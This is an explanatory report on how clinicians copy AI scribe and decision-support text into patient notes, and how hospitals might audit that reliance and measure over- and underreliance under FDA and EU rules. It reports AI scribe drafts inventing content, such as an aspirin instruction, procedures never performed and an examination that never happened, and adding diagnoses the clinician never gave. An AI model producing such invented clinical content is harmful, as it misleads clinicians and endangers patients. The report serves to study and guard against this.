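A clinician may ask a language model about a patient in a separate window and paste part of the answer into the record, or may start from a complete AI draft. One clinician quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* said an AI scribe now completes the history, the physical examination, and the assessment and plan.

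Other software suggests text as a clinician types. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* describes a tool that suggests the next sentence or two in the conclusion of an eye clinic's discharge letters, which covers the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. Its developers trained it on about 80,000 of the hospital's old letters, so its suggestions probably resemble what colleagues wrote about similar patients. A suggestion may therefore be wrong for the current patient even if it is true of most similar patients.

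AI scribes can make it hard to tell whose reasoning a note contains. If a physician tells a patient that he probably strained a muscle because it hurts when she presses on it, and the scribe records this, the reasoning is hers. If the scribe adds a diagnosis or a reason that she never gave, it is acting as decision support. Clinicians in Irvine described drafts that listed an old illness, mentioned only in passing, as a current diagnosis, or presented a possible diagnosis as definite.

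### Copy and paste as a precedent

Clinicians were signing text they hadn't written long before language models. Healthcare Innovation's *Clinicians Copy and Paste About Half of Text in EHR Progress Notes* describes a UCSF Medical Center study of 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 clinicians, which used a record system that tracks the source of every character. In a typical note, clinicians had typed 18% of the text and copied 46%, and the system had imported the other 36%.

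*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of tracking on 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of notes by residents (physicians in specialist training) rose from 42% to 56%, and the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%.

A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 residents' notes against drug records, scan reports, orders and other sources. All the assessments contained copied text, and 46% included text from another author. The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%), mostly in the assessment and plan. The text left out something, such as an antibiotic the patient was receiving, in 320 cases, contradicted the record in 143, and was out of date in 58. One outdated sentence reported that a patient's blood oxygen had improved and that the team was stopping a heart drug,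 but the oxygen level had since fallen and the team had restarted the drug.

These counts don't show that copying caused the errors, because the reviewer didn't check the typed text for comparison. A resident who types a plan from scratch can also forget an antibiotic. Outdated statements were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text, but the other two kinds of error were not.

Copying also has legitimate uses. Researchers quoted by the American Medical Association call it a "rational response" to record systems that scatter information across many documents. Clinicians still worry about it. For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students at the university where Grattan and colleagues worked. All of them thought copying could introduce errors, and some admitted forgetting to update what they had pasted. They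 also described people taking text from colleagues' notes without crediting it or checking it for errors. Some faculty members didn't want students to copy at all, because students learn to reason about a case by writing the note.

### Two copied histories

The AHRQ commentary discusses two real cases, including one in which a man's record had listed a caesarean section and a hysterectomy for several years. Someone had copied his wife's medical history into his record, and nobody corrected it until a new physician read the file. This mistake was conspicuous, but a drug allergy copied from her record would have looked plausible and might have affected his treatment.

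The other patient was a 38-year-old man who had crashed a motorcycle. From day 5 to day 10 in hospital, his physicians' notes repeated an examination automatically copied from an earlier note, including the phrase "moves all extremities". On day 9, a nurse recorded that he could not move his legs and that the team knew. A scan on day 13 showed a large collection of blood pressing on his spinal cord. Surgeons operated, but six months later he remained almost completely paralysed below the neck.

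The case does not establish that copying delayed the scan. MacDonald points out that an investigator could conclude from the notes that the team had ignored the nurses or never examined the patient. But the nurse may have told a different team, or nobody. The physicians may also have noticed the paralysis and failed to update the text. Because they reused the text of an old examination, their notes can't show what they found on any of those days.

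### What is known about AI drafts

In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health used an ambient scribe to create 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report the problems that the physicians found when they rated 356 of the drafts:

| Problem in the draft | Drafts affected | Rated as a serious risk if uncorrected |
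|---|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Contained invented information | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Misused something said during the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Showed bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Invented information was the most common source of serious risk. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned. In all, 19 drafts (5.3%) contained at least one serious problem. The true number may be higher, because the physicians checked drafts of their own visits from memory, usually hours later. The review *For the record* notes that omissions are particularly hard to spot, since the reader has to notice what is missing.

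Physicians typically changed 9% of the words in a draft, and they left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) unedited. Signing a draft unedited can be reasonable, since about two-thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem. Taylor and colleagues don't report how many of the unedited drafts contained errors. They had ratings for 356 drafts and editing data for 960, but didn't analyze the two together.

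Clinicians also differ in how much they edit. Among the Davis physicians, each physician's average ranged from 2% to 69% of words changed. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians into three groups by how they edited. Of these, 175 made moderate changes, 28 rewrote heavily, and 4 accepted drafts almost unchanged.

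Clinicians do make substantive corrections. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a second study from Irvine, examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Forty per cent of the passages included changes to tests, procedures or orders, 26% included changes to diagnoses, and only 4% included changes to how certain a statement sounded. When clinicians did change the certainty, they more often reduced it, according to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026).

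When a clinician adds "likely" to a diagnosis, an auditor can't tell from the word alone whether the clinician considered this patient and had doubts or added it out of habit. One specialist interviewed in Irvine, as legal protection, had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out.

### Measuring copied rationale

No published study appears to have measured how often clinicians copy the reasoning of AI decision support into notes without independent justification. Any estimate must therefore be inferred from related evidence, such as evidence on copied human text and scribe drafts. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists accepted 41%, 66% and 68% of the text that an AI suggested for their reports. They may have checked every accepted phrase against the X-ray, so these rates don't measure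 unjustified copying either.

A hospital could audit AI text in patient records mostly with data it already has. It would first save the exact text the software displayed, the time it appeared, and the patient data the model had. For an AI scribe, it should also keep the transcript of the visit, which helps to separate reasons the physician spoke aloud from reasons the model added. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study in Melbourne, set a precedent by collecting the transcript, the uncorrected AI note and the final note for each visit.

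The auditor then calculates how much of the signed assessment matches the AI text:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{words in the signed assessment that match the AI text}}{\text{all words in the signed assessment}}$$

An audit should count matching text as AI-written only when it runs for several words, because any two notes share phrases such as "the patient has". The vendor in the Davis pilot calculated the share of a draft that physicians retained as 1 minus the number of edits divided by the number of words in the final note. If a physician deletes 200 words from a 300-word draft and signs the other 100, every word in the signed note came from the AI, but the formula gives 1 − 200/100, or −100%. The formula measures editing effort, so an auditor who wants to know how much of a signed note came from the AI needs a different one.

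A clinician's note will share some words with an AI draft about the same patient even if the clinician never saw the draft. A hospital could estimate this baseline overlap by having the software write drafts that clinicians never see. If notes overlap 12% with hidden drafts and 55% with visible ones, showing the draft accounts for about 43 percentage points of the overlap.

Next, the auditor lists each finding the assessment cites as a reason and looks for it elsewhere in the chart, as the reviewer in Oregon did. Laboratory results and drug doses are easy to check, but a physical examination may be documented only in the note itself. The auditor should therefore record findings with no other source separately from findings the chart contradicts.

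The last step is to look for reasons specific to the patient that were not in the AI text, such as "pain returns when I press on the fourth rib". Such a reason suggests that the clinician thought about the case herself. Its absence is weaker evidence that she did not, because busy clinicians often write little. The auditor should also read a sample of notes that share little wording with the AI text, since a clinician can put the AI's argument into her own words without checking it.

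### An examination that never happened

In another version of the constructed embolism case, the language model drafts the sentence "Pulmonary embolism is unlikely because there is no calf swelling or tenderness on examination." The physician has not examined the man's legs. She keeps the sentence, adds "Treat as muscle strain. Ibuprofen and discharge home." and signs.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
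| Overlap with the AI text | 14 of 22 words (64%) |
| Cited finding | Contradicted by the triage nurse, who recorded a swollen left calf |
| Reasons absent from the AI text | None |

This shows that the assessment cites a false finding that came from the software. It doesn't prove that the physician skipped the examination, because she might have looked at his legs and missed the swelling. The auditor would have to ask her, preferably the same day, or ask the patient whether anyone had examined his legs.

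A physician who examined a patient's legs, found them normal, and kept the same sentence because it was correct would also have an overlap of 64%. A hospital that disciplined clinicians for high overlap would discipline her along with the physician who never examined the legs, and would encourage both to reword the AI's sentences.

If an AI draft refers to a test that nobody performed and the statement remains in the signed note, the clinician either didn't check it or checked it badly. The review *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which one of 50 AI-assisted notes described procedures that had never taken place.

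An audit could therefore count how many of the software's errors remain in the signed notes. At the rate the Davis physicians reported, 1,000 drafts would include about 115 with invented information. If the invented information in 30 of those drafts reached the signed record, clinicians would have let 26% through. This rate would not measure how often clinicians copied correct reasoning without thinking, but unlike overlap, it can't rise when they check the AI's text properly and agree with it.

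Auditors could also study correct reasoning if the software withheld its draft in a random sample of visits until the clinician had typed one line giving her own assessment and the main reason for it. She could then use as much of the draft as she liked, and the auditor would have her independent assessment for comparison.

Auditors should also decide in advance how to treat missing data. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236153 Notes* (2026) excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded editing time. Clinicians may have used these notes unedited, edited them later in another system or discarded them. A review of signed notes alone would also miss discarded drafts. In the emergency departments studied in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 17,780 scribe recordings led to only 13,400 signed AI notes.

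### Grading care from notes

Researchers and hospital committees often judge a clinician's reasoning from what she wrote. Several of the experiments described earlier gave points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis. A clinician who pasted in a language model's list could earn most of those points without considering any of it. The same could happen when reviewers grade notes from routine care. Even reviewers who don't know which clinicians had access to the AI would credit the AI's wording to the clinician.

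In the Nigerian study, physicians who only read the notes were more impressed by the AI feedback than those who had examined the patients. Copied wording may be one reason, though the study didn't test this.

HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which reviewers scored notes from 11 AI scribes lower than notes by human note takers on five standardised cases. So whether reviewers are biased towards or against AI text may depend on the tool and on what they are looking for.

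Reviewers can avoid part of the problem by grading orders, prescriptions and referrals, which affect the patient regardless of who wrote the explanation. If they need to grade the reasoning, they could do it twice, once with the AI-derived passages hidden. The drop in score would show how much of the apparent reasoning came from the software, although a clinician who checked the draft and agreed with it would also lose points.

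### When a copy looks like a second opinion

A later reader may count the AI's output twice. Suppose the night physician gives the man a 20% chance of having an embolism, or odds of 1 to 4. She would order a scan at anything above 5%. She sees that the software rates an embolism as unlikely, and she trusts it enough to divide the odds by three. That gives 1 to 12, or about 8%, so she would still order the scan.

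The night physician then reads the day physician's note, which also concludes that an embolism is unlikely. If she takes it for an independent opinion of equal weight, she divides the odds by three again, gets 1 to 36, just under 3%, and doesn't order the scan. But if the day physician copied the AI's reasoning, the note added no evidence and she should have stayed at 8%. If the day physician had examined the man and reached the same conclusion, the second adjustment might have been justified. She can't tell from the wording which happened.

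Software that reads the chart has the same difficulty. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) point out that people copy, summarise and code signed notes, and that other AI tools read them. They argue for checking the first draft and also measuring how small errors build up across the record after signing.

*From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on AI in critical care, proposes that researchers who analyse notes report how similar consecutive notes are, how much of each note the system filled in, and how long after the assessment the clinician signed it. A model could then give less weight to duplicated notes or make no prediction. These safeguards would catch a sentence repeated from yesterday's note, but they would miss AI reasoning when it first appears in the chart unless the record also kept the AI text for comparison.

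### Should clinicians record the AI's advice?

The opinion article *AI in clinical documentation* (KevinMD, 2026) describes how accountability becomes unclear when the model generates the reasoning, the vendor disclaims responsibility and the clinician signs. If the note doesn't mention the AI, a reviewer can't tell what the decision was based on, and mistakes are harder to trace. For example, a hospital that discovers its embolism score ignores operations at other hospitals will want to find every patient whose physician decided against a scan because of a low score.

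There are reasonable objections to recording AI advice in patient notes. Notes are already long, and readers would soon skip a sentence about AI that appeared in every one. A physician who records that she rejected a warning creates evidence against herself if the warning proves right, so a strict rule requiring such records might lead her to follow advice she doubts or avoid asking for it. A label such as "AI-assisted" also doesn't show whether she checked the content. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, which considers patients who read their own notes online, cites an argument that disclosure rarely changes results unless people can act on it or someone enforces a standard.

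Automatic tracking would meet some of these objections. According to Healthcare Innovation, the Partnership for Health IT Patient Safety recommended that record systems make copied text easy to identify and keep its source available. The reviewer in Oregon could already highlight copied passages and hide the rest, and a similar display could mark AI text. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) evaluated the usability of a related idea for AI summaries. Tracking adds no words to the note, but it would miss advice that a clinician read on another website and retyped.

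Tracking also can't show why a clinician followed or rejected the advice, which the next reader often needs to know. A hospital could log all AI text automatically and ask clinicians to mention the advice only when it changed their decision or when they overruled a serious warning. In the embolism case, one line would be enough: "Low risk score disregarded because it doesn't include his knee replacement three weeks ago." The night physician would then know why someone had questioned the score.

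## Measuring these failures after a system is deployed

A hospital that logs the text its AI tools display can extend the log to monitor all six failures. For every patient the software assesses, including those for whom it raises no alert, the log should record the model's input data, version and output, what appeared on the clinician's screen and when, and what the clinician then ordered and wrote.

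### What to measure for each failure

| Failure | Data needed | Denominator | Comparison | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | First judgment, advice, final decision, reference standard | Cases with a correct first judgment and wrong advice | How often clinicians drop a correct first judgment when they reconsider a case without AI | Very few eligible cases |
| Rejecting correct advice | The same, plus the clinician's reason | Cases with a wrong first judgment and correct advice | How often the same clinicians follow wrong advice that contradicts them | Reviewers may not know about a good reason for the rejection |
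| Ignoring explanations | Log of when the clinician opened the explanation, reference standard | Wrong-advice cases in which the explanation contained a clue to the error | How often clinicians open explanations when the advice is correct | A clinician can open an explanation without reading it |
| Losing time | Times of advice, orders and notes, including after hours | All patients the software assessed | Similar patients with the AI output hidden | A change in when clinicians type can look like a change in workload |
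| Looking less at the patient's own data | Chart-access log, advice, findings in the chart | Cases in which a finding in the chart contradicts the advice | Similar cases with the AI output hidden | The clinician may have learned of the finding at the bedside |
| Copying the reasoning | AI text, signed note, rest of the chart | AI drafts that contain a false statement | How often the same statement appears in notes written with the draft hidden | Correct reasoning copied without thought goes uncounted |

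The rates in the first two rows are 1 minus relative self-reliance and 1 minus relative AI reliance. These rates cost the most to measure because experts must review cases. Software can measure chart access and times, so a hospital might check those every month and review decisions once a year.

It should also repeat the review, both after each major change to the model and when the model stays the same. AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant over time when an AI system rarely makes errors, and may gradually lose the skill to do the task alone. A good result in the first three months may therefore not last.

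### Why acceptance rates are not enough

Most systems can already report how often clinicians accept their advice. Like an override rate, that figure combines two behaviours:

$$\text{acceptance rate} = c \times a + (1 - c) \times b$$

Suppose clinicians accept 90% of an AI system's advice, and the hospital knows from earlier testing that 95% of the advice is correct. The clinicians might be rejecting all of the wrong advice and accepting 94.7% of the correct advice, or they might be accepting all of the wrong advice and 89.5% of the correct advice. To distinguish these cases, the hospital has to know which pieces of advice were wrong, because the acceptance rate and the model's overall accuracy are the same in both.

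Clinicians' acceptance rate can also change while the advice stays the same. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulated psychologists reviewing an AI's assessments of depression and trauma, and adding a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. This doesn't predict how real clinicians would respond, since one of the program's rules turned weakly preferred overrides into acceptances. But acceptance could also rise at a hospital that adds an extra click to its override button, if clinicians who only slightly prefer to override accept the advice instead.

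### Finding out which advice was correct

The hospital needs a reference standard that doesn't depend on the AI's advice or the clinician's decision. It can get one by having blinded experts review a random sample of cases. The hospital should first remove the AI's advice, any AI-written text and the final decision from each chart. Otherwise a reviewer who reads "embolism unlikely" in the note may be influenced by the same sentence that misled the physician. Two clinicians then independently read the chart as it stood when their colleague made the decision, and a third settles any disagreement.

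Chart reviewers still depend on what someone wrote down, as the note readers in the Nigerian study did. A hospital could estimate how often chart reviewers are wrong by having a second clinician examine a few patients the same day.

Later test results are more objective, but clinicians decide whom to test partly on the AI's advice. Suppose 1,000 patients receive a low embolism score and 20 of them have a clot. Physicians scan 100 patients and find 8 clots. If the hospital assumes the 900 unscanned patients have no clots, it will count 8 wrong scores instead of 20. The 12 it misses include every patient with a clot who wasn't scanned because of the low score, and those are the cases the hospital most wants to find.

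Staff can identify some missed diagnoses by phoning patients after 30 days and searching other hospitals' records for new diagnoses, emergency visits and deaths. This isn't conclusive, because a small clot may dissolve unnoticed and a new one may form after the visit. Many patients may also not answer, as happened in Penda's rollout.

Knowing the outcome can make reviewers judge a decision too harshly. The hospital could ask one group of reviewers to use all the later information to establish what disease the patient had. Another group, without that information, could judge whether the decision was reasonable when the clinician made it.

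### Finding out what clinicians would have done alone

To tell whether wrong advice caused a wrong decision, the hospital also needs evidence of what clinicians would have decided without it.

For a random one in ten patients, the software could ask the physician to choose "scan" or "no scan" before it reveals the score. This takes a few seconds, but it may change how she uses the advice. Because the patients are selected at random, the hospital can estimate that effect. If physicians normally accept 80% of the advice but accept 70% when they have to answer first, answering first lowered acceptance by about 10 percentage points.

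The ethical concerns are modest. The hospital should exempt emergencies in which even a short delay is dangerous. It should also promise not to use physicians' first judgments to discipline them, because physicians who fear being marked wrong may enter the answer they expect from the software.

In a silent period, the hospital runs the software on real patients for some weeks before launch but hides the output from clinicians. It can measure the model's accuracy on its own patients and see what clinicians decide unaided. Comparing these weeks with the weeks after launch is less reliable, because the season, the staff and the mix of patients may also have changed. A silent period held years after launch has a further limitation, because clinicians may by then have learned from the software or lost some of their own skill.

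A silent period before launch doesn't take away help that patients were already getting, but the hospital may hold a correct warning about a patient in immediate danger. Penda faced a similar problem when a young adult died after the system produced warnings that were hidden from clinicians. A hospital should decide beforehand whether someone will watch the hidden output and which warnings that person must pass on. Passing on the most serious warnings protects patients, but their clinicians are then no longer working unaided.

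With randomised withholding, the software could hide its advice for a randomly chosen 5% of patients after launch. Patients with and without the advice attend during the same weeks, so a change in season or staffing affects both groups equally. Clinicians must be able to see when the software is off, because a physician who didn't know that warnings were hidden could take an empty screen to mean that the software had found nothing wrong.

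The result also depends on whether a study randomises patients, clinicians or clinics. If the software hides its advice for some of a physician's patients, she can still apply to them what she learned from its advice on others. The comparison then measures only the immediate effect of the advice. To include the effect on her skills, the hospital would have to randomly assign some clinicians or clinics to work without the software for months.

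Withholding the AI's advice is ethically defensible only while there is real doubt about whether it helps, and becomes harder to justify as evidence of benefit accumulates. An ethics committee should review the plan, and the hospital should exclude alerts with proven benefit from the study, tell patients about it and agree in advance on results that would end it.

Deliberately showing a physician a falsely low score for a real patient would measure overreliance directly, but it would expose the patient to harm without benefiting them. Correcting the score before the physician can discharge the patient would reduce the danger, but the physician may already have dropped a test or told the family not to worry. The physician would also have reason to distrust the next correct score.

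A hospital can safely plant errors in cases where nobody's care depends on the answer. For example, it could mix X-rays from past patients into a radiologist's work list, with the AI's original mistakes attached, and keep the resulting reports out of patients' records. The radiologists should know that this happens from time to time. They would read the X-rays in their usual setting and at their usual pace, which few experiments achieve, but the extra X-rays would take time away from current patients.

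### How many cases to review

Suppose the hospital wants to estimate how often clinicians accept wrong advice, to within 10 percentage points either way. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the number of wrong-advice cases:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.10^2} = 96.04$$

The hospital therefore needs 97 cases in which the AI was wrong. The value 0.5 assumes that clinicians accept half of the wrong advice, the rate that requires the largest sample. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, reviewers have to read about 97/0.05 = 1,940 cases to find 97 errors.

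Measuring strict overreliance requires more cases, because only those with a correct first judgment count. If first judgments are correct 70% of the time, the hospital needs 139 cases with wrong advice to get 97 that count, which means about 2,780 cases in total. Measuring underreliance requires far fewer. The AI is right in 95% of cases, and the first judgment is wrong in 30% of those, so about 340 cases would be enough.

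These figures are probably too low for overreliance, because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for clinicians too. If first judgments were correct in only 41% of wrong-advice cases, as in the Swedish study of ear infections, the hospital would need about 4,740 cases. The formula also treats every case as independent, although some clinicians accept far more advice than others. If 20 clinicians each contribute about five of the 97 cases, and each tends to respond to advice in the same way from case to case, the required number can easily rise by a third or more.

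Even then, an estimate of 40% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 50%, so the hospital couldn't tell whether a training course had reduced overreliance from 40% to 35%. Halving the margin of error to 5 points would require four times as many cases.

### Reviewing disagreements first

For a yes/no decision, reviewers measuring strict overreliance can skip every case in which the physician's first judgment agreed with the AI's advice. If the first judgment was correct and the advice was wrong, the two must have disagreed. With the rates above, they disagree in 32% of cases, so the hospital would still need about 2,780 first judgments but would review only about 890 cases.

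Measuring these failures requires finding cases where the advice differed from the physician's first judgment, made before seeing the advice. Logs more often record whether the final decision matched the advice, but by then a physician who gave in to wrong advice agrees with it. A hospital that reviewed only overridden advice would therefore find underreliance but miss all of the overreliance.

Reviewing only disagreements also makes the AI look worse than it is, because that is where most of its errors are. It misses the cases in which the AI and the physician made the same mistake as well. The hospital can correct for both problems by reviewing a smaller share of the agreements and weighting the results. In this invented example, a record system has saved physicians' first judgments for 14,000 patients:

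| | AI and first judgment disagreed | AI and first judgment agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,480 | 9,520 |
| Share reviewed | 1 in 5 | 1 in 35 |
| Cases reviewed | 896 | 272 |
| AI wrong | 98 | 6 |
| AI wrong and final decision wrong | 42 | 6 |

Each reviewed disagreement represents 5 patients, and each reviewed agreement represents 35. The AI was therefore wrong for about 98 × 5 + 6 × 35 = 700 patients, or 5% of the 14,000. Without weights, the error rate would appear to be 104 of 1,168, or 8.9%.

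Strict overreliance is 42 of 98, or 43%. It needs no weights because all 98 cases come from the same column and had the same chance of selection. But the share of all wrong advice that physicians ended up accepting does need them:

$$\frac{42 \times 5 + 6 \times 35}{98 \times 5 + 6 \times 35} = \frac{420}{700} = 60\%$$

The unweighted figure would be 48 of 104, or 46%. The weighted figure is less certain than it looks, because half of the accepted errors come from only six reviewed cases. If reviewers had found three, the estimate would have been 53%. A hospital that wants this figure should review more of the agreements.

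### Patients for whom the software stays silent

Karraz and Shahin propose that clinicians treat the absence of an alert, or a low-risk score, as evidence that a patient is safe, without considering how often the system misses disease. They call this "AI omission trust". They suggest that clinicians are more reassured the more they trust the system, and that time pressure gives them another reason to stop looking. They present this as an untested hypothesis.

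AI omission trust overlaps with the older concept of an omission error, but adds the explanation that the clinician thought of a diagnosis and dismissed it because no alert appeared. A physician who misses an embolism after the software raised no alert may never have thought of the diagnosis, in which case AI omission trust would not be the cause. In the British breast-screening experiment, readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark. This fits the hypothesis, but the AI's marks may also have drawn the readers' attention to other parts of the image.

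The absence of an alert justifies some reassurance. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of an embolism, and the software gives false alarms for 20% of patients without one. If it detects 90% of embolisms, the chance after no alert falls to 1.4%. If it detects only half of them, the chance falls to 6.5%. A physician who scans when the chance is above 5% should therefore be reassured enough to skip the scan only with the more sensitive software. Researchers could test the hypothesis by telling physicians how often the software misses an embolism and seeing whether this changes how they respond when it gives no alert.

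Incident reports would rarely reveal the problem. Karraz and Shahin point out that if the software and the physician both miss a clot, the report describes a diagnosis missed by a clinician. The person filing it may not know that the software was running. Karraz and Shahin also argue that this harm leaves no trace because the system produced nothing to log, but a hospital that logs every run, including those below the alert threshold, can automatically attach the result to any incident report about that patient.

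They also argue that requiring clinicians to make an independent judgment before seeing the AI's advice cannot help when the AI gives none. In their example, a radiology department requires that judgment only when the AI has flagged an X-ray. Requiring it for every X-ray before revealing any result, including "no findings", would also cover the X-rays the AI didn't flag, but would take more time.

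To find the cases the software misses, a hospital has to review patients without alerts, most of whom do not have the disease. It can start with those most likely to have had it, such as patients with a positive scan, a prescription for a blood thinner, an unplanned return or death within 30 days, or a score just below the alert threshold. It should then add a random sample of the rest. Suppose 600 of 20,000 patients without alerts meet one of these criteria, and reviewers find 40 embolisms among them. They also review a random 970 of the other 19,400, or 1 in 20, and find one more, which represents about 20 patients. This gives an estimate of about 60 missed embolisms, whereas a simple random sample of 1,570 patients would probably have found about five. The estimate is still rough because a third of it comes from one patient.

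Reviewers next check how many of the embolisms missed by the software the physicians also missed. To learn whether the lack of an alert contributed, the hospital needs to compare these cases with similar patients from a period or group in which the software's output was hidden and would also have included no alert. If physicians miss 30% of such embolisms when they know the output is hidden, and 45% when they can see that there is no alert, the lack of an alert probably added 15 percentage points. One hospital may have too few missed embolisms to show this, so several may need to pool their data. A single hospital could more easily compare how often physicians examined the patient's legs.

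### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers early, small-scale studies of AI decision support in live care. It says researchers should report how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its recommendations, whether it changed their minds, and what errors, safety problems and usability issues arose. A hospital could use it as a checklist for its first months with a system. But the guideline only covers how to report a study, so it doesn't require anyone to monitor the system afterwards. Agreement rates must also be compared with a reference standard to show whether users were right to rely on the system.

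The current US guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. It is not legally binding. Software must meet four conditions to fall outside the definition of a medical device. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends describing the intended patients, the data the software needs, and how its developers built and tested it. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected patient data. That might not have helped the man with the new knee, because software can't report that an operation is missing from its data if nothing there suggests he had one.

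The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review. Its example is software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, which remains a device. An embolism score for an emergency department would probably be one too. In its guidance, the FDA defines automation bias to include both commission and omission errors and notes that developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it does not ask hospitals to measure either error. Separate rules cover the other requirements for devices. A developer can therefore satisfy the condition by making review possible, even if clinicians seldom do it.

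The European Union's AI Act addresses overreliance more directly. Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, remains in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not set a maximum rate of overreliance or a method of measuring it.

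Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to its instructions, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system causes indirectly, so a fatal decision based on wrong advice could count, provided someone discovers the connection. Six months may be too short for a yearly review or for investigating a cancer that appears two years later, so a hospital may want to keep logs longer where privacy law allows.

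None of these duties applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Medical devices are in the second group. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that legislators rejected a proposal to move these devices to a part of the Act where few of its requirements apply, so manufacturers will have to follow both the AI Act and the medical device regulations.

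The requirements for medical devices could still change. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so hospitals would still have to assign oversight, monitor and keep logs. The Commission must also publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should plan to monitor high-risk systems after sale.
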